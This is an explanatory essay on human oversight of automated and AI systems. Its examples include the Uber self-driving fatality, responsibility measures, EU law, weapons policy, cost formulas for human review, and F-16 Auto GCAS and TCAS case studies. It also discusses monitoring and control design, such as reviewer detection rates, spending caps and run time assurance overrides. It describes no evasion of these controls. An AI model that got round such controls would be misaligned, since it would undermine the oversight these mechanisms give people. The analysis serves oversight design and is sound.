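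Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but she objects to judging them without also judging the designers, managers and regulators who determined what the operators could see and do.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds:

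| Seconds before impact | Car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle in its path and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
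| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the lane. Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator to act during the pause. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

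The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber turned it off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After her death, Uber found a way to run both systems together.

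The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of her driving time looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's.

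The criminal case was narrower. Sheila Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, reviewed it because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. In her letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence in July 2023 and received three years' probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages while the programme played on another phone, and that putting her in the car alone made a crash inevitable. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

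Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. The company also stopped testing in Arizona, but only the operator was convicted of a crime.

*Moral Crumple Zones* appeared before the prosecution, and its central idea only partly fits the case, because Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and suitable intentions. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, but she lacked self-control. The NTSB called long distraction like hers a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it should have expected this. Vasquez deserved some of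 the blame, but Uber had built a system in which a common human lapse was enough to kill someone.

### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much a person working with an automated system contributes to the outcome. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties in someone's job, from causal responsibility, her actual influence on what happens. An employer can easily assign someone the duties without giving her that influence.

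Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of two outcomes has a 97% probability, the entropy is only about 0.2 bits, because a guess will nearly always be right. In its simplest form, the measure is

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the system's final action. H(Z) is the uncertainty about that action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known, which only the person's own contribution can resolve. If she always follows the recommendation, knowing it is enough to know the action, so no uncertainty remains and her responsibility is zero.

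Take an operator who decides whether to fire at objects that a machine has labelled as targets or non-targets. Working alone, she would be right 69% of the time. The two kinds of object are equally common, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and she has some information that the machine lacks. If she combines this with the machine's label as well as possible, Douer and Meyer's method gives these results:

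| Machine alone is right | She should overrule it in | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 69% of cases | 18% of cases | 69% |
| 84% of cases | 3% of cases | 20% |
| 93% of cases | 0.2% of cases | 2% |

The better the machine, the stronger her own evidence must be to justify overruling it. With the best machine in the table, she should overrule it about once in 530 cases. She has the final word every time and makes no mistake by agreeing, but the outcome depends almost entirely on the machine. Telling her to be more independent would make the results worse.

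The person's share of responsibility grows if she and the machine's designers disagree about what matters. For example, if she regards hitting a civilian as far worse than the designers did, she has reason to reject the machine's advice even though it identifies targets better than she does. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, a large disagreement raises the person's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. They also find that someone who must approve an action and someone who can veto it may have equal responsibility, if both have time to decide and would make the same choices. Their calculation does not include time.

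The measure gives a responsibility score of 100% to an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin, because the recommendation doesn't help anyone predict what she will do. An operator who reverses the machine once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.15%, even if that one decision prevents a massacre. The measure also averages over many situations, so it can hide a moment like the one in Tempe, when the software did not act and almost everything depended on whether Vasquez was watching. This makes it better for finding out whether a person's approval is a formality than for deciding how much blame she deserves.

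### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads this as requiring a person in the loop. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by employing someone to approve every decision, but Green notes that European regulators don't accept such rubber-stamping as human involvement.

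Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to trust the machine too much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that, under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The overseer may be on the loop, seeing only some decisions, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this can protect people better than a clerk who approves every decision without thought.

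These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI bring claims, but withdrew it in February 2025. Wilson and colleagues point out that the draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have rewarded companies for adding a human in name only. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that for now contracts, if anything, will settle whether a company's human fallback is real.

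### Human control of weapons

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't say that a person must approve each attack, though people often read it that way. It also doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, though many would need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A commander might satisfy the directive by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon find targets by itself.

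The commitment on nuclear weapons is clearer but weaker. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. It also covers only the decision to launch, so a country could automate Stanislav Petrov's job of judging warnings without breaking the commitment.

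Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, which lets any country block an agreement, and they have not produced a binding treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The Geneva group was due to take its proposals to a review conference in November 2026.

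Proposals from these talks, and from a separate series of summits on military AI, call for human judgment and control appropriate to the situation. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents can make such judgment and control impossible even when a person approves the attack. Suppose a commander asks an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which cameras to consult, which readings to trust and when it has seen enough, then names a truck. The commander sees only the answer and has little basis for questioning it. Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake, but she considers a ban unrealistic. A US defence strategy of January 2026 called for agents in work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

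### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon openly disputed who sets the limits. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Pentagon officials objected to a private supplier deciding how the armed forces could operate. They said they had no wish to use AI for weapons without human involvement, or for illegal surveillance. After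 Anthropic refused to drop its conditions by a deadline in late February, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point about accountability. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier that might object during an operation. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when neither American law nor the Pentagon's own directive bans fully autonomous weapons. A manufacturer may also know more than its customer about how its product fails, and would face some of the blame if it sold the product for a use it considered unsafe. If the Pentagon really had no such use in mind, the disagreement was mainly about who could change the rule later.

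### Green's criticism

All these rules assume that a person can supervise the machine if the law requires it. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found very little evidence for that assumption. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining that word precisely.

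Green writes that human supervisors tend to miss errors and also make harmful corrections. American judges often overrule programs that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher towards black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, by contrast, police officers trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green concludes that requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rule. The requirement makes a faulty program look safe enough to adopt, then lets the agency and the seller blame a junior employee.

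Green acknowledges that supervision sometimes works, as when child welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their program's errors. Results differed between that office and the courts, which is a reason to test supervision in each workplace before relying on it, and a law can require such a test. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval. He would forbid algorithms that are untrustworthy or violate basic rights, even with a supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats ways of measuring effectiveness as part of effective oversight.

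An agency could test how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing 100 cases with known errors into their ordinary work. If they caught 90, the agency could be fairly confident that they catch between 82% and 95% of errors like those. It would learn less about how they handle unfamiliar errors, and reviewers might be more careful if they knew about the test. Armies would have to rely on exercises, which can't reproduce the fear and confusion of battle.

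Even an imperfect test would make it harder to use a supervisor as a moral crumple zone. If Uber had measured how often its operators looked away from the road, it would have had to change the job or accept the risk knowingly. Prosecutors would then have had evidence about the company's choices as well as the video of Vasquez.

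## Choosing where the person goes and dividing control

An organisation that has measured how many errors its reviewers catch can work out whether their checking is worth what it costs. A check prevents some wrong actions, but it also stops some good ones by mistake and delays them all. On average, it pays to have a person check an action when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × C + D

Here p is the probability that the machine is wrong, d is the detection rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops), and L is the loss from a wrong action. On the right, f is the share of good actions that the reviewer stops by mistake, C is the loss from stopping one, and D is the loss from delaying each action, including the reviewer's time.

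Suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 actions (p = 0.01) and each wrong action costs $1,000. The reviewer mistakenly stops 3% of good actions at a cost of $10 each, and every check costs $1 in delay. The left side is 10 × d, and the right side is 0.99 × 0.03 × 10 + 1, or about 1.3, so the check breaks even at a detection rate of about 13%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would barely have exceeded that rate.

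If engineers improve the machine until it is wrong once in 1,000 actions, even a perfect reviewer saves $1 per action and costs $1.30. L, the cost of a wrong action, would have to exceed $1,300 to justify a perfect reviewer, or $2,600 to justify one who catches half the errors.

Making the check quicker or checking fewer actions can make it worthwhile again without a larger L. Speed matters because delay accounts for most of the cost. If D falls from $1 to 10 cents, a reviewer needs to catch only 40% of the errors. To see the effect of checking fewer actions, suppose 50 of every 1,000, such as deleting files or paying a new supplier, carry 80% of the risk. The machine is wrong in 1.6% of those, so a reviewer who catches half the errors saves $8 per check at a cost of about $1.30. Checking only those 50 actions gains about $335, while checking all 1,000 loses about $800.

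### What the formula leaves out

The detection rate d is fixed in the formula, but people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. A company that improves its machine should therefore measure d again.

An average loss can also obscure a rare catastrophe. Suppose that of every 1,000 wrong actions, 999 cost $100 each and one costs $900,000. The average is still about $1,000. A reviewer who catches half of the small errors but would miss the huge one has a detection rate of almost 0.5, but she saves only about $50 per error instead of $500. The formula also treats a certain loss of $1,000 as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion. A company that couldn't survive the second has good reason to pay more than $1,000 to avoid it.

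Often nobody knows p. If a new machine makes no mistakes in its first 1,000 actions, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. With the costs above, a reviewer who catches half the errors is worth having at any error rate over 0.26%, so this perfect record isn't enough to decide whether to keep her. It is also a poor guide to what the machine will do when its work changes.

Accountability is also missing, though an organisation can at least put a price on it. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches half the errors costs about 80 cents more per action than she saves. A council might pay that so that families can question an official about a refusal, but it doesn't get the accountability it paid for if the official has no power to change the decision.

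### Default on silence

The default on silence is what the system does when its reviewer gives no answer, for example because she has fainted, frozen or lost her connection. A system that needs her approval does nothing, while one that gives her only a veto goes ahead. The two designs can produce the same decisions when she answers in time, so the choice between them matters mainly when she doesn't.

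Going ahead without an answer costs p × L on average, and doing nothing costs (1 − p) × C. With the original figures these are $10 and $9.90, so the default hardly matters. If the machine is wrong only once in 1,000 actions, going ahead costs $1 and doing nothing still costs about $10, so it is safer to go ahead unless a person vetoes the action. But if a wrong action would wipe out customer records at a cost of $100,000, going ahead at that same error rate costs $100 on average, and the system should wait.

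A bank transfer to an unfamiliar account should normally need approval, because a day's delay is only a nuisance, while money sent to a thief may be gone for good. A backup program should normally run unless someone stops it, because an unnecessary copy does little harm. Many trains use a third arrangement, in which the driver has to keep pressing a pedal or answering an alert, and the brakes come on if she stops. This works because a train can usually stop safely. An aircraft in flight can't, so Garmin's Autoland, which Daleo reports is available on more than 15 aircraft models, flies to a runway if the pilot doesn't respond.

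When a supervisor can veto a system's actions, her silence can mean that she agrees or that she isn't there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes safety software that looks for missing "heartbeats", signals that a component sends regularly to show that it is working. A supervisor could do something similar by answering a simple prompt every few minutes. If she missed one, the system could start waiting for approval before any action that it can't reverse. People can answer such prompts by reflex, though, so an answer proves only that someone is present.

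### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter over Arizona turned so hard that blood drained from his brain and he passed out. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times. Then the jet rolled its wings level and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

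Pilots who pass out this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The student didn't have 27 seconds, so a better warning would not have helped him. The Navy's Super Hornets have a system that only warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, the plane hits the ground. In November 2025 the Navy began looking for a supplier of a system that recovers the plane automatically.

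The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite navigation and a stored terrain map to repeatedly calculate the path the jet would take if it started to recover now. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the recovery. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Engineers could test this single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots trust it because they would do much the same themselves.

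*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many such systems as supervisors that leave the pilot alone until safety is in danger. The usual roles are therefore reversed, with a person acting and a machine on the loop. The designers gave this machine three rules, in order of priority:

| Rule | Some of the requirements under it |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | The recovery must not send the jet out of control. The pilot can interrupt it. It does not start during refuelling in the air, or if a part it relies on has failed. |
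| Do not interfere (or "impede") | It does not start during a landing. The pilot can turn the system off, or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. |
| Prevent collisions | It starts when the recovery path would meet the terrain plus a margin, and ends as soon as the jet will clear the ground. |

Hobbs and colleagues report that ranking collision prevention last among the collision-avoidance system's priorities was critical in getting pilots to accept it. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Suppose one design prevents 95% of these crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off half the time. Another prevents 85% when it is on, and stays on 95% of the time. Overall, the first would prevent about 48% of the crashes and the second about 81%.

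The second rule also explains why the system waits so long. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system can take over without interfering.

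Waiting also gives the system better evidence about the pilot. Suppose pilots make 10,000 steep dives, and in one of them the pilot has passed out. Ten seconds before the last chance to recover, nearly all the jets are still diving, so a system that acted then would interrupt nearly all 9,999 healthy pilots to save one. If all but nine of the healthy pilots have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds remain, the probability that a diving pilot needs help has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. But waiting leaves little margin for error. The student's jet was falling at more than 900 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds left a margin of about 1,350 feet, and a serious mistake in the terrain map could have used that up.

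### The record of saves

In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. The Air Force began using it in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. The latest dated count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, also lists 12 F-16s saved, along with 13 pilots.

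These are small numbers, but *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. Around 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. By July 2020 it had already saved more than 10 lives. The forecast may have been too low, or the Air Force may count some pilots who would have recovered without help. The student in Arizona almost certainly would not have recovered, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time.

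A list of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the FAA on fitting similar systems to light aircraft, use a measure that includes them:

risk ratio = (crashes outside its design + crashes it tries but fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes without the system

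If 100 crashes would happen without the system and 20 happen with it (15 of the first kind, 4 of the second and 1 of the third), the ratio is 0.2. A ratio above 1 would mean the system does more harm than good. This is close to the break-even test, except that the machine is now checking the person.

LeClair and colleagues weigh the three kinds of crash differently. They suggest adapting limits from an existing system that keeps aircraft apart. Failures to clear the terrain could happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours. False recoveries that create a risk of collision could happen at most once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route. The "do no harm" limit would therefore be 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for preventing collisions. They cite the 737 MAX as the reason to count such harm, because its MCAS system kept acting on a single faulty sensor. Auto GCAS,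 by contrast, must not start a recovery if a part it depends on has failed.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, so it is clear whose command counts when the two conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, two crews over southern Germany had no such clear rule. A Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed a visual warning from his screen and cut the main telephone lines, so German controllers who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

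Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descends, and so does the Tupolev |
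| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller expected the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing, which would stay level. TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders, so he didn't know he was contradicting one when he repeated his instruction.

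The Tupolev's pilots had conflicting guidance. Their manual gave great weight to the controller's instructions, and the international rules didn't clearly settle which order to obey. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a collision in January 2001 after a similar conflict between orders. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, didn't change its procedures until 2003, when it required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite.

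TCAS is the better choice for those last seconds because it gives the two crews compatible orders and updates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. But almost any clear rule would have been better than none, since these two aircraft would probably also have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed the controller.

A rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. The *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, notes that pilots often don't respond to TCAS orders exactly as expected. It proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot so that the aircraft responds automatically, a capability Airbus had already developed and certified. This would remove the crew from the part of the task they have the least time for.

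### Dividing control by stage and by time

Designers can divide a task between a person and a machine. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on how to do this. They conclude that automating the steps of gathering information, analysing it and carrying out an action tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. They see more reason to keep a person involved when the stakes are high, the situation is uncertain, or the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

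These criteria sometimes conflict. Complex tasks are less suitable for full automation, but people also find it harder to spot a machine's errors in them. Irons and colleagues have so far given their criteria only a preliminary test, on three scientific tasks that include annotating genomes. The criteria cover office and laboratory work, where a person usually has time to think. Auto GCAS rightly automates the decision in a task with very high stakes, because an unconscious pilot can't make it.

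The time available therefore has to come first:

| Time before serious harm | Who decides | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds or less | The machine, within limits that people set and tested in advance | The machine acts |
| Up to several minutes | The machine, while a trained person can stop it | The system moves to the safest state it can reach |
| Hours or days | A person, using information that the machine has gathered and analysed | The action waits |
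| Before the system starts | People, who choose its goals, limits and defaults | The system stays off |

Systems in the second row are the hardest to design, because people overestimate what a supervisor can do in a minute. It may be better to slow the process until it belongs in the third row, as exchanges do when they halt trading.

The first row depends on limits that a machine can enforce. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general method called run time assurance, of which Auto GCAS is one example. A simple program receives every command before the machine does. It passes commands on unchanged while the machine can still avoid the danger, and overrides them when it is about to lose that ability. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't crashed yet, but it has already lost it. If a car can slow by a metres per second every second, it can stop within s metres only if its speed v satisfies

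v² ≤ 2 × a × s

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second every second, needs 64 metres to stop. The program doesn't intervene when the driver has 100 metres of room to stop, but brakes hard just before that falls to 64.

The program works regardless of why the driver is speeding or whether the driver is a person or an AI model. This is why Hobbs and Li think run time assurance is the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave. But the method only works if sensors can measure the danger. Nobody has a formula for how close an email is to misleading a customer, so an office system needs cruder limits, such as how much money it may spend and whom it may contact.

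Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refunds a day. 9,950 of them average $20 and the other 50 average $4,000, so each group totals about $200,000. Checking a refund takes ten minutes and costs $5 in staff time. If a reviewer catches half the errors, checking a $4,000 refund saves more than it costs when the agent is wrong more than once in 400 cases. For a $20 refund, the agent would have to be wrong more than half the time. Checking all the large refunds takes a little over eight hours of staff time a day, while checking every refund would take more than 200 people working full time.

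The managers could therefore set the refund policy, let the agent pay small refunds by itself, and require approval for large ones. If nobody answers, a large refund waits until the next day. The agent also needs a limit on the total it pays, because a fault could make it pay the same small refund thousands of times without any of the payments requiring approval. A cap of $250,000 a day on small refunds would leave room for ordinary variation and automatically stop the repeated payments, however fast they went out.

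Reviewers who see only the 50 largest cases may forget what an ordinary refund looks like. The shop could also give them 20 randomly chosen small refunds a day, which would add about three hours of work. If a new fault affected 5% of small refunds, the sample would have a 64% chance of including one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Reviewers would take about 500 days on average to find a fault that affected one refund in 10,000, but the shop could afford to lose the roughly $20 a day it would cost.
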